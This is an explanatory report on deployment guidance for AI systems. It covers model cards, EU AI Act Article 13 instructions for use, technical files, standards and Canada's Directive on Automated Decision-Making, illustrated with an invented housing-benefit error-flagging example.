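# Deployment guidance for AI systems: intended use, excluded uses, monitoring and human oversight

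## What deployment guidance is and who writes it for whom

Deployment guidance is the written information an organisation needs to use an AI system properly. It covers what the system is for, which uses its maker rules out, when it is likely to fail, how to monitor it and how much human supervision it needs. In European Union law the usual term is "instructions for use". Elsewhere the same material appears in a model card, a product label, a user guide or a contract. "Deployment manual" is a convenient general name for any of these documents.

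The company that built an AI system usually writes its deployment guidance. The guidance is for the organisation that has bought the system and now has to run it, such as a hospital, a bank or a benefits office.

### Why the maker and the user need a document between them

The company that builds a system knows what data it used, how it tested the result and where the tests went badly. It often knows little about the office where the system will run, including who will read the output, how rushed they are and what happens to the people concerned. The organisation that uses the system often knows those things but little about how the developer built and tested it. *Recital 93*, a passage from the preamble to the EU AI Act (the European Union's general law on AI) reprinted by Mishcon de Reya, says that risks can come from how people use a system as well as from its design. It adds that the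 organisation using the system can spot risks the developer did not foresee, because it knows the setting and the people affected.

IBM researchers Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *FactSheets* that data scientists build AI services while the customers are mostly software developers, and that many businesses lack the expertise to judge these services. They feared a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's term for a market in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, so sellers get no reward for quality.

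A hospital case shows how the gap can become dangerous. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that estimated, at admission, a patient's risk of dying during the hospital stay. The model performed well on past records, on data from other hospitals and in live use. The team had agreed to use it to prompt earlier conversations about the goals of care and earlier palliative care for high-risk patients. Then, in a discussion of workflow, someone asked whether the model could also help decide who should get an intensive care bed.

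The mortality model's accuracy figures did not rule out using it to prioritise patients for intensive care, but the team was worried because of a pneumonia model from 2015. In that model, patients with asthma appeared to have a lower risk of death. They did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who withheld intensive care because of the low score would remove the treatment that had kept it low. The mortality model could have the same flaw, so *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, the study that evaluated it, includes a one-page fact sheet that rules out using the model for this purpose or to limit patients' treatment. The developers could work out why the use was unsafe, but they learned that anyone wanted it only by talking to the people who would use the model.

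Readers cannot always use the information they are given. In the interviews for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, AI experts described a "language barrier" with clinicians, and clinicians complained of developer jargon. Participants suggested using statistical terms that doctors learn in training, such as "false positive". Under *Recital 72* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), providers should likewise write for the needs and foreseeable knowledge of the organisations they expect to use the system.

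### Provider, deployer, purpose and misuse

An invented example, the benefits case, makes the Act's definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page easier to follow. A software company sells a local authority a system that reads applications for housing benefit and flags those likely to contain an error. An officer checks each flagged application and decides what to do about it.

A **provider** is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the system. In the benefits case, the software company is the provider. If the authority had instead hired a contractor to build the system and had then run it under its own name, the authority would be the provider and would have to write instructions for itself.

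A **deployer** is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Here the deployer is the local authority. An applicant who asks a chatbot at home for help with the form is not a deployer, because that use is personal.

The **intended purpose** is the use that the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, technical documentation, and promotional and sales materials and statements all help establish it. If a provider restricts a system to housing benefit in the instructions but promises in a brochure that it will find errors in any kind of benefit, the provider cannot treat the instructions as the only statement of purpose.

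**Reasonably foreseeable misuse** is use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. It does not require bad faith. An officer with a long queue might refuse a flagged application without opening it. Or the authority's payment software might read the flag and withhold payment before any officer has looked at the case, even if nobody decided to misuse the system.

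**Instructions for use** are the information a provider gives the deployer, in particular about the system's intended purpose and proper use. The EU AI Act requires them for high-risk AI systems, which carry its most extensive duties and include systems that decide eligibility for public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists the required contents.

### The documents a reader may meet

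Instructions for use are one of several documents that can accompany an AI system. These documents overlap in content but are meant for different readers.

| Document | Usual author | Main readers | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Developer of the model | People choosing a model or building on it | One trained model: its intended use, test results and limits |
| System card | Company offering the complete system | Customers, outside experts, the public | The model together with the product around it: risks, safeguards, performance |
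| Instructions for use | Provider | Deployer | How to use the system properly, and within what limits |
| Technical file | Provider | Regulators and assessment bodies | Evidence that the system meets legal requirements |
| Usage policy | Provider | Customers and their staff | What users may and may not do with the system |

A model is the trained component that turns an input into a prediction. A system also includes the data feeds, the screen, the rules for what happens next and perhaps several other models. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) traces the system card to Meta, which argued that documenting the model alone is not enough because risk arises throughout the chain from data to product. Arnold and colleagues had made a similar point about services, noting that safe components can combine into an unsafe system and that it may be possible to build a safe system from unsafe components. In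 the benefits case, a model card could give the correct error rates and still leave out the payment software that acts on the flag.

A usage policy is normally binding because it is part of the terms on which a customer gets access. *Policy Cards* (2025) describes model cards and system cards as largely descriptive, since they report how a developer trained or tested something without setting binding rules for its use. In practice developers mix the two. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) found warnings about unsuitable uses alongside terms that refer to licences, laws and policies. For example, the documentation of the language model Falcon-180B lists "Production use without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation" as out of scope. This is more an instruction to the deployer to do its own checking first than a limit on the task.

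The technical file, which the Act calls technical documentation, is written for national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that independently assess certain products. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider to draw it up before the system goes on the market, keep it up to date, and use it to demonstrate compliance to these readers. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the required contents, starting with the intended purpose, the provider's name and the system's version. Deployers should not expect a file written for this audience to double as a manual, but the intended purpose should be the same in both documents.

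Inside a large provider, no single team knows enough to write all of this. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate templates for data, models and applications, each completed by the team responsible. The application team records the intended use, the limitations and how users interact with the system, and refers to the other teams' documents for the rest. Most of what a deployer needs would come from the application team.

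Deployers rarely receive such orderly guidance. According to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), developers scatter their documentation across white papers, code repositories, model cards, system cards and blog posts, so hospitals, schools and public agencies lack a clear view of a model's risks or of what changed between versions. A deployer then has to compile its own manual and ask the provider for the missing information.

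### Where these documents came from

Much of the vocabulary predates the AI industry's interest in it. *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), the EU's law on machinery, defined reasonably foreseeable misuse as use not intended in the instructions but which may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The AI Act keeps this idea and adds interaction with other systems as a possible cause. The directive also required manufacturers to warn users, where appropriate, against wrong uses that experience had shown might occur.

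The directive required manufacturers to design out danger as far as possible, then protect against what remained, and only then inform users about the residual risk. The technical file also has a precedent in machinery regulation. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, describes a "technical construction file" that manufacturers use to show that a machine conforms. EU medical-device law bases a device's intended purpose on what the manufacturer says on the label, in the instructions and in promotional material.

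AI researchers took up the idea of product documentation in 2018. That August, Arnold and colleagues at IBM posted their FactSheets proposal. They modeled it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer gives written assurance, often based on its own tests, that a product meets a standard. An AI supplier would answer questions about the service's intended use, testing and expected performance on unfamiliar data. Arnold and colleagues wanted the scheme to be voluntary at first. They conceded that a FactSheet could not fully prevent customers from using a service for other purposes, innocently or maliciously, but said it could form the basis of a service agreement.

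Model cards followed within months. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed a record of one or two pages with nine sections. The section on intended use has three fields: primary intended uses, primary intended users and out-of-scope uses. Warning labels on food and toys inspired the out-of-scope field, where a sample entry reads "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word).

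The two example cards in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" show what a good exclusion looks like. The card for a model that detects smiles in photographs rules out using it to detect emotion and explains that the people who labelled the training pictures went by physical appearance, not underlying feelings. A buyer could hardly have guessed that from the accuracy figures. The card for a model that scores comments for toxicity excludes fully automated moderation and judgements about specific individuals.

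Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's reliability depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they recommended using cards alongside outside audits and other checks. The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) still has the same three fields, although *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) found that fewer cards discuss inappropriate uses than intended ones.

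Both proposals mainly served people who choose or build software. Sendak and colleagues, prompted by the intensive-care question, wrote instead for clinicians treating patients. Their one-page "Model Facts" label follows the layout of product information for food, drugs and medical devices, with sections headed "Uses and directions" and "Warnings". Their example label is for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The warnings restrict the model to settings where it has been evaluated, exclude patients who have already had a first episode of sepsis, and forbid using it to assign treatment automatically. A hospital that adopts the model needs a new label with local performance figures. The designers wanted the proposed label rigorously tested before anyone adopted it.

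### The benefits case in numbers

A performance figure in any of these documents means little until the reader can turn it into a count of cases. In the invented benefits case, the authority receives 40,000 applications a year, and 2,000 of them contain a material error, one that would change the decision or the amount paid. The system flags 4,000 applications, of which 1,200 contain a material error. It therefore flags 2,800 applications incorrectly and misses 800 that contain a material error.

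| | Material error | No material error | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 2,800 | 4,000 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 35,200 | 36,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 38,000 | 40,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real errors that the system flags, which here is 1,200 ÷ 2,000, or 60%. The other 800 are *missed errors*, applications that contain a material error but that the system didn't flag.

*Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, which here is 1,200 ÷ 4,000, or 30%. The other 2,800 are *false flags*, so an officer will find no material error in seven out of ten flagged applications. The system still catches six times as many errors as the same number of random checks would. Only 5% of all applications contain an error, so 4,000 random checks would catch about 200.

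Whether that is good enough depends on who is judging it. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of surveillance, where the people watching may care most about missed cases and the people being watched about false alarms. Similarly, a benefits office loses money on some of the 800 missed errors, while the 2,800 applicants who are falsely flagged may wait longer for their rent money.

We know the count of 800 only because the example fixes the total number of errors in advance. A real authority that checked only flagged applications would know the system's precision but not its sensitivity. To estimate sensitivity, it would also have to check a sample of the applications the system did not flag.

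## What EU law requires the instructions to say

Article 13 of the EU AI Act sets out what a provider must tell the deployer of a high-risk AI system. Providers do not have to comply with it yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as public benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

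Paragraph 1 of the article requires providers to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Paragraph 2 requires instructions for use to accompany the system, in digital or other form. The information in them must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", as well as relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers. Paragraph 3 lists the minimum contents.

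### The list in Article 13(3)

The table below paraphrases the list in the European Commission's text of the Act, consolidated as of 27 July 2026. The last column gives a line the software company in the benefits case might write.

| Item | What the instructions must contain | When it applies | Benefits case |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Name and contact details of the provider and of any authorised representative in the EU | Always (representative: "where applicable") | The company's name, address and support line |
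| (b)(i) | Intended purpose | Always | "Flags housing-benefit applications likely to contain a material error, for an officer to check" |
| (b)(ii) | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: the metrics, the level tested, the level to expect and what could change it | Always | "Finds 60% of applications with a material error; 30% of flags are correct; results may worsen when benefit rules change" |
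| (b)(iii) | Circumstances, in proper use or foreseeable misuse, that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk | Always | "Refusing a flagged application unread may deny a person money they are owed" |
| (b)(iv) | Technical features that help to explain an output | "Where applicable" | "Each flag shows which answers on the form contributed most" |
| (b)(v) | Performance for particular people or groups | "When appropriate" | Separate error rates for self-employed applicants |
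| (b)(vi) | Specifications for input data, or other relevant facts about the training and test data | "When appropriate" | "Accepts completed online forms; we have not tested scanned paper forms" |
| (b)(vii) | Information for interpreting the output and using it properly | "Where applicable" | "A flag is a reason to check, not a finding of error or fraud" |
| (c) | Changes the provider had already planned when it first assessed the system's compliance | "If any" | "We will retrain the model each April on the new benefit rates" |
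| (d) | Human oversight measures under Article 14, including technical aids to interpretation | Always | "An officer opens every flagged application and can dismiss the flag" |
| (e) | Computing resources, expected lifetime, and maintenance with its frequency, including software updates | Always | "Supported for five years, with monthly updates" |
| (f) | How the system lets the deployer collect, store and interpret its logs | "Where relevant" | Where the record of each flag is kept and how to export it |

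Six of the twelve entries apply to every high-risk system, and the other six apply only if a condition is met. Article 13 does not specify who judges whether a condition is met. In practice the provider decides first, because it writes the instructions.

The condition on group performance matters most for applicants. Suppose that 1,000 of the system's 4,000 flags fall on self-employed people and only 150 of those are correct. Precision would be 15% for the self-employed and 35% for everyone else (1,050 correct flags out of 3,000), a difference that the overall figure of 30% doesn't show. The wording allows a provider to argue that group figures are not "appropriate", but the provider would struggle to make that case for a system that affects people's rent.

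The accuracy entry must give both the level the provider measured in testing and the level the deployer can expect, which can differ. If the company tested the system on applications made under last year's rules, the test result alone is not enough. The instructions must also name known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy.

The entry on misuse covers only circumstances that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, so it leaves out misuse that merely wastes officers' time. The list also has no separate entry for excluded uses, unlike the original model card. A provider could therefore describe the danger of refusing applications unread without explicitly ruling it out.

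The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, uses an application for a public benefit scheme to show why explanations matter. If nobody can find out why a system reached a result, it may be hard to judge whether it put the applicant at an unfair disadvantage. But the entry on explanation is conditional and concerns the system's technical capabilities. It does not require a provider to add an explanation feature to a system that has none, although the general duty in paragraph 1 might.

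### How the instructions bind the deployer

Unlike a model card, instructions for use will bind the organisation that receives them, because Article 26(1) requires deployers to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to use the system in accordance with them. The July 2026 amendments did not change this wording, which is on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. If the software company writes that an officer must open every flagged application before anyone withholds payment, the local authority has to arrange its work accordingly, for example by training staff (an organisational measure) or disconnecting the flag from the payment software (a technical one).

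This gives the provider some control over the deployer's costs. If the system flags 4,000 applications a year, an instruction that two officers check each one would mean 8,000 checks a year. A provider worried about blame has a reason to write demanding instructions, since a deployer that ignores them takes on more of the responsibility. Article 26(3) lets deployers decide how to organise their own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated, but it doesn't let them drop the measures. It would help a buyer to estimate the cost of following the instructions before signing the contract.

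The deployer also needs the instructions for its own legal assessments. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. When a deployer must carry out this assessment, Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires it to use the information supplied under Article 13. The authority could use the error rates in the instructions to work out how many applicants will face a needless check, and consider how to limit the delay to their payments. If the instructions left out the error rates, the authority would still have to carry out the assessment and would need to find the figures elsewhere.

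Public bodies must also assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the current version of this requirement, Article 27. The public body must describe where in its work it will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer and what it will do if that harm occurs. It must take the provider's Article 13 information into account when it describes the harms, and describe human oversight as set out in the instructions. It must then notify the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products on sale, of the results. Since July 2026, the Act has allowed deployers to refer to their data protection assessment, or include parts of it, instead of repeating the work.

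Distributors have a smaller role in this chain. Before supplying a system, they must verify that instructions accompany it, but this particular check does not cover the quality of the instructions.

### The technical file behind the instructions

The technical file required by Article 11 must include the instructions for use, as the European Commission's page on Annex IV shows. An inspector can therefore compare what the provider told its customers with the evidence the provider had. The amending regulation did not change Annex IV.

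| Subject | In the instructions | In the technical file |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Metrics, tested level and expected level | Test data and procedures, signed and dated test reports, and why the metrics suit the system |
| Groups of people | Performance, when appropriate | Degrees of accuracy for the groups on which the provider intends the system to be used |
| Human oversight | The measures | An assessment of which measures the system needs |
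| Planned changes | The changes and their effect on performance | A detailed description, and how the system will stay compliant |
| Risks | Circumstances that may lead to harm | The provider's whole risk management system |

Annex IV is also conditional, since its contents apply only "as applicable to the relevant AI system". But a provider that leaves group figures out of the instructions will often still need them for the file, and a deployer can reasonably ask for them. Article 11 gives the deployer no right to see the file, so if the authority in the benefits case wants the test reports, it should secure access to them in the contract.

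As amended, Article 11 of the AI Act lets small and medium-sized enterprises, and companies slightly above that size, supply the technical documentation required by Annex IV on a simplified form that the Commission must produce. The amendments did not provide a simplified version of the Article 13 list, which sets out what the instructions must contain.

### When the duties start

The duties on high-risk systems were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and access to public benefits. According to the amending regulation, they were delayed because standards, other guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late. The later date, 2 August 2028, applies to AI covered by the product laws listed in Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, therefore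 gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

Systems already in use have longer to comply. Whether the benefits system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose and on the final version of the Commission's draft classification guidelines. Suppose it is high-risk and the authority starts using it in early 2027. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk rules would then apply only if the system's design changed significantly after 2 December 2027. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

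According to the regulation's preamble, the exception depends on when the first unit of that type and model lawfully went on the market or into service, so it also covers copies bought later. A second authority that bought the same unchanged product in 2028 would also have until August 2030. A public body could therefore run a high-risk system for two years and eight months after the main start date without receiving Article 13 instructions. If it wants them sooner, it can copy the list into its purchase contract. It cannot postpone the data protection assessment, because the GDPR already applies.

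The amending regulation moved the EU's machinery law to a part of Annex I where Article 13 does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements for AI to the machinery law itself, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Medical devices as the older model

Makers of medical devices have worked with detailed rules on instructions since the 1990s. The current rules are in Annex I to the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. A device's instructions must state its intended purpose, including the conditions it treats or detects, the patients it is meant for and, as appropriate, its intended users. They must also list contra-indications, the circumstances in which the device should not be used. Other required contents include the device's performance, remaining risks, side effects, any special training the user needs, and what to do if the device malfunctions or its performance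 changes in a way that may affect safety. Instructions for software must also state the minimum requirements for hardware, networks and IT security.

Some of these device rules go further than Article 13. Contra-indications correspond directly to a list of excluded uses, which the AI Act does not require. Device instructions must also give a date of issue, identify the latest revision, and tell users to report serious incidents to the manufacturer and the national authority. Article 13(3) requires neither a date nor a version number. But the device rules let manufacturers omit instructions for some lower-risk devices that people can use safely without them, and the AI Act makes no such exception for high-risk systems.

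An AI system that is also a medical device can fall under both laws. The guidance document MDCG 2025-6, which the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group issued with the AI Board in June 2025, treats the two sets of requirements as complementary. Manufacturers can include the AI Act's documentation and procedures in those they already maintain for the device. For example, if a company sold a sepsis model like the one on Sendak and colleagues' "Model Facts" label in the EU as a high-risk device, the warning against using it after a first episode of sepsis would belong under contra-indications. The same document could also contain the facts about logs, training data and planned changes that are on the AI Act's list.

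That guidance predates the 2026 amendments, which may shorten the combined list. The amended Act lets the Commission limit some requirements, including those of Article 13, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must publish guidelines on combining the two kinds of law by 1 August 2027 and adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. A device maker drafting instructions now should expect to revise them before August 2028.

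### The state of the standards

Article 13 requires a provider to state its system's accuracy but does not specify how to measure or present it. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply this kind of detail. These are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a provider complies with a standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission explains that this *presumption of conformity* shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that disagrees has to show that the system does not comply.

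Providers don't have to use the standards. A provider that doesn't use them must describe its own solutions in the technical file and does not get the presumption of conformity.

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including transparency, human oversight, logging and accuracy. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, are writing them in a joint committee. By October 2026 they had published only one, EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July as the first standard supporting the Act. It covers quality management, the internal procedures a provider uses to keep its work up to the required level. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links it to Article 17 of the Act. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on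 quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Following the standard may give a provider a sound procedure for writing manuals, but it doesn't prove that a particular manual satisfies Article 13.

The drafts most relevant to the instructions are in the prEN 18229 series ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). Part 1 covers logging, so it is relevant to item (f) of the list. It reached public enquiry, when outsiders can comment, on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months after the due date of 12 February 2025 shown in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. Part 2 covers transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as requirements and guidance mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market.

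Part 3 deals with human oversight. Comments on the draft closed on 7 October 2026, according to the German standards institute DIN's entry for it, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The table of contents divides oversight into reviewing results afterwards, intervening after an alert and monitoring continuously. The draft has clauses on testing for automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and on letting a person disregard, override or reverse a result. One clause covers the instructions for use. Another sets conditions for measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, including limits on the remaining risk. Depending on its final wording, this clause could limit how far a provider can give its customers more work instead of fixing a design problem.

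### Whether a list of topics is enough

Article 13(3) lists subjects but sets no minimum for any of them. It prescribes no metric, sample size or minimum accuracy. The benefits case shows how little a provider might disclose. The system handles 36,400 of the 40,000 applications correctly, counting the 1,200 correct flags and the 35,200 error-free applications it leaves alone. The company could therefore print "accuracy: 91%", which is true and gives a level of accuracy with a metric. But software that never flagged anything would score 95%, because 38,000 applications contain no material error. An officer who read only "91%" would not know that seven in ten flags are wrong.

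Standards may fill part of the gap. A standard on transparency could require providers to report errors in a form that readers can use, and the Commission says it will check each standard against the Act before publishing its reference. But the draft transparency standard is meant for every sector, so it can hardly specify which error rates a benefits office needs. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, also pressed the Commission to be more open about how the standards are being written, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft standard on human oversight, which is not much for a software company but may deter an applicants' advice group that wants to know what the authority should have received.

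Guidelines may help sooner. The amended Article 96 requires the Commission to issue them on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, with particular attention to smaller firms and local public authorities.

The other reply is that the requirements should be proportionate, because the same article has to cover benefits software, exam scoring and surgical robots, and a single accuracy threshold for all of them would make little sense. Article 13(1) therefore requires "an appropriate type and degree of transparency". This is a good argument against fixed numbers in the Act, but it does not justify a vague manual. The amended Article 17(2) makes a similar distinction for quality management. The arrangements must be proportionate to the size of the provider's organisation, but the rigour and protection needed for compliance stay the same.

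The objection is right about the list but leaves out the first two paragraphs of the article. The 91% figure is correct, but information that hides the proportion of wrong flags is hard to call complete or relevant. Article 13(1) also ties the degree of transparency to the duties that providers and deployers have to fulfil. This suggests that a deployer can test the instructions, without waiting for a standard, by asking whether it could carry out its own duties using them alone. The authority has to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. If they give only the 91% figure, and officers find one month that 80% of flags are wrong, the officers cannot tell whether the system has got worse.

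## What Canadian rules ask for

Canada has no general AI statute, so it has no counterpart to Article 13 that covers high-risk systems in every sector. Its requirements come from several instruments. The most detailed is the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the federal government wrote to control its own use of automated systems. Others include guidance for makers of medical devices, a guideline for banks and insurers, and a voluntary code for generative AI.

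### The AI act that lapsed

In June 2022 the government introduced an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27. It would have placed duties on organisations that design or deploy "high-impact" AI systems. The bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025 (Gowling WLG), because prorogation ends a session and its unfinished bills. Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *Canada Trends and Developments*, call the AI provisions the most contested part of the package. They think this helps explain why the government later dealt with privacy separately.

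The new privacy bill, C-36, followed on 15 June 2026. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as narrower than its predecessor because it leaves out AI legislation. It would still require a private organisation to explain, on request, an automated system's prediction, recommendation or decision if it could significantly affect someone. A company that buys such a system would need information from the supplier to explain its output, so the bill might indirectly improve deployment guidance. The bill is not yet law. *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) reported in September that its fate depended on the autumn session. The government also launched a national AI strategy in June 2026, but it does not bind anyone outside government.

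Some provinces have their own rules. Quebec's private-sector privacy law requires an organisation to tell people when it makes a decision about them by exclusively automated means and, on request, to give them the main factors behind the decision. These duties do not apply if an officer really decides each case. Ontario passed a law in 2024 allowing it to regulate AI in its public sector, but Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues note that much of the detail depends on regulations the province has yet to publish.

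### Whom the Directive binds

The Treasury Board is a committee of federal ministers that sets rules for how departments are run, and its Secretariat maintains the Directive. The Directive took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that a department developed or bought after 1 April 2020. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers about 97 institutions. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, because of the agency's founding law, or the armed forces, although it does cover the Department of National Defence.

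The Directive does not bind provinces, cities or private companies, so a Canadian local authority could buy the system in the benefits case without having to comply. Suppose instead that a federal department buys the same system to check 40,000 applications a year for a federal housing benefit.

The Directive would cover the system even though the system refuses nobody. It defines an automated decision system as technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", and it applies whenever such a system contributes to an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The scope guide includes cases in which a system gives an officer a score, summary or recommendation and the officer makes the final decision. A flag that prompts an officer to look for an error clearly falls into this group.

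Drawing the line there makes sense because the flag determines which 4,000 applicants undergo a check and may influence what the officer expects to find. If the rules covered only final decisions, a department could avoid them by having an officer approve every output with a click.

The Directive excludes simple automation. The scope guide's examples are checking whether an applicant has filled in every mandatory field, and sorting applications by age or province under rules that leave no room for judgement. But the Directive isn't limited to AI. It would cover a hand-written scoring formula if officers had used their own judgement to choose the criteria.

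The rules also exclude testing on sample data, but they cover a pilot once its output contributes to decisions about real applicants. A department could not try the flags on 500 live applications before doing the paperwork.

Systems from before April 2020 come under the Directive if the department significantly modifies them. Routine retraining does not count as a significant modification if the system still works in much the same way. Using the system for a different service does count, so a department that extended an old housing-benefit system to disability benefits would have to treat it as new.

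### What a department must test, record and publish

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme responsible for compliance, unless the department's head names someone else. The EU, by contrast, gives the main duty to write the documents to the system's supplier. In the benefits case, the department would have to produce the documents itself, including the parts that rely on information only the supplier has.

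The department must consult its lawyers at the concept stage. Before launch, it must have a process for testing the data and the model for unintended bias. For the housing-benefit system, this testing should reveal the lower precision for self-employed applicants. The department must also confirm that the data are relevant, accurate and up to date.

Canadian rules require peer review for systems above the lowest of four impact levels. At levels II and III, the department must consult at least one qualified expert, who may come from another government body, a university, a non-governmental organisation or a specialist contractor. At level IV, it must consult at least two. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before launch. A contractor the department pays can be the only reviewer, so publication is an important check on a lenient review.

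Systems at those levels also need a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the federal government's method for assessing how a policy affects people of different sexes, ages, races and abilities.

A department must tell applicants before the decision that an automated system is involved, and afterwards how they can challenge the decision. If it refuses someone a benefit with the help of a system at level II or above, it must give that person a meaningful explanation. For the housing-benefit system, saying only that the software flagged the form does not meet this requirement. The applicant needs to know why the officer refused, and the officer may have found a problem unrelated to the flag.

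After launch, the department must monitor outcomes on a schedule, record the system's decisions and publish information on how effective and efficient the system is. The requirements for staff training and human involvement also depend on the impact level.

A department that buys proprietary software must keep the right to access and test it for purposes such as audits, investigations and court cases, and the right to let outsiders do the same. This goes further than the EU's Article 11, which gives deployers no right to see the technical file. The right is only useful if it's in the contract, because the Directive does not bind the supplier.

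Departments can apply to a federal review board for an exception to a requirement. If they fail to comply, the Treasury Board can take measures under the Financial Administration Act, the law on how the government manages its money and departments. The Directive is a binding internal rule, but it sets no fine and creates no compensation scheme for applicants.

### What the amendments changed

The government has amended the Directive several times. The changes announced in the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) took effect on 25 April 2023. They extended the rules to internal services such as hiring, and required departments to publish the impact assessment and peer review findings before launch. New systems had to comply by 25 October 2023 and existing ones by 25 April 2024.

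Another review began soon afterwards. The Secretariat consulted on new wording until 8 January 2025 and planned to publish the result in late spring, according to its wiki page *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The table below compares the 2023 text with the draft in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

| Subject | 2023 text | November 2024 draft |
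|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Unintended bias and other unfair effects | Adds accuracy and effects on human rights |
| Records | The system's decisions | Adds complaints, unexpected impacts and occasions when a person overrode the system |
| Peer review | Experts review the system, or the department publishes its specifications in a peer-reviewed journal | Experts also review the impact assessment and supporting documents; no journal alternative |
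| Notice at level I | None | Plain-language notice |
| Approval at levels I and II | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| Source code | Publish custom code the government owns, with exceptions | No duty to publish |
| Reporting | Publish information on effectiveness and efficiency | Also send the Secretariat a summary, before launch, of how the use is fair, effective and transparent |

The new duty to record overrides and complaints would probably improve deployment guidance the most. If officers dismissed 70% of flags in the first year and 85% in the second, the department would have evidence of a problem from the officers' existing work, and the draft would require it to use such findings to correct the system. Losing the source-code rule matters less for this case, because the rule covered only code the government owned.

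At least some of the changes are in force. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guidance page dated 28 May 2026, refers to the duty to approve each updated assessment and to a second reporting requirement, neither of which was in the 2023 text. The page also numbers several clauses differently from the draft, and the draft deleted the 2023 transition dates without proposing new ones, so a department should use the published Directive for exact wording and transition dates.

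### How the Algorithmic Impact Assessment works

The Algorithmic Impact Assessment is an online questionnaire that determines a system's impact level. It has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it. Each answer earns points, which add up to a *raw impact score* for the risk questions and a *mitigation score* for the others.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | What it covers |
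|---|---:|---:|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, people affected, legal authority |
| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities, who built it, who is accountable |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its output, whether it keeps learning |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision it makes or supports |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment, and whether they are reversible |
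| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security, bias and accuracy |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Whom the department consulted and what it did with their concerns |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 | Data quality, procedural fairness, privacy |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | |

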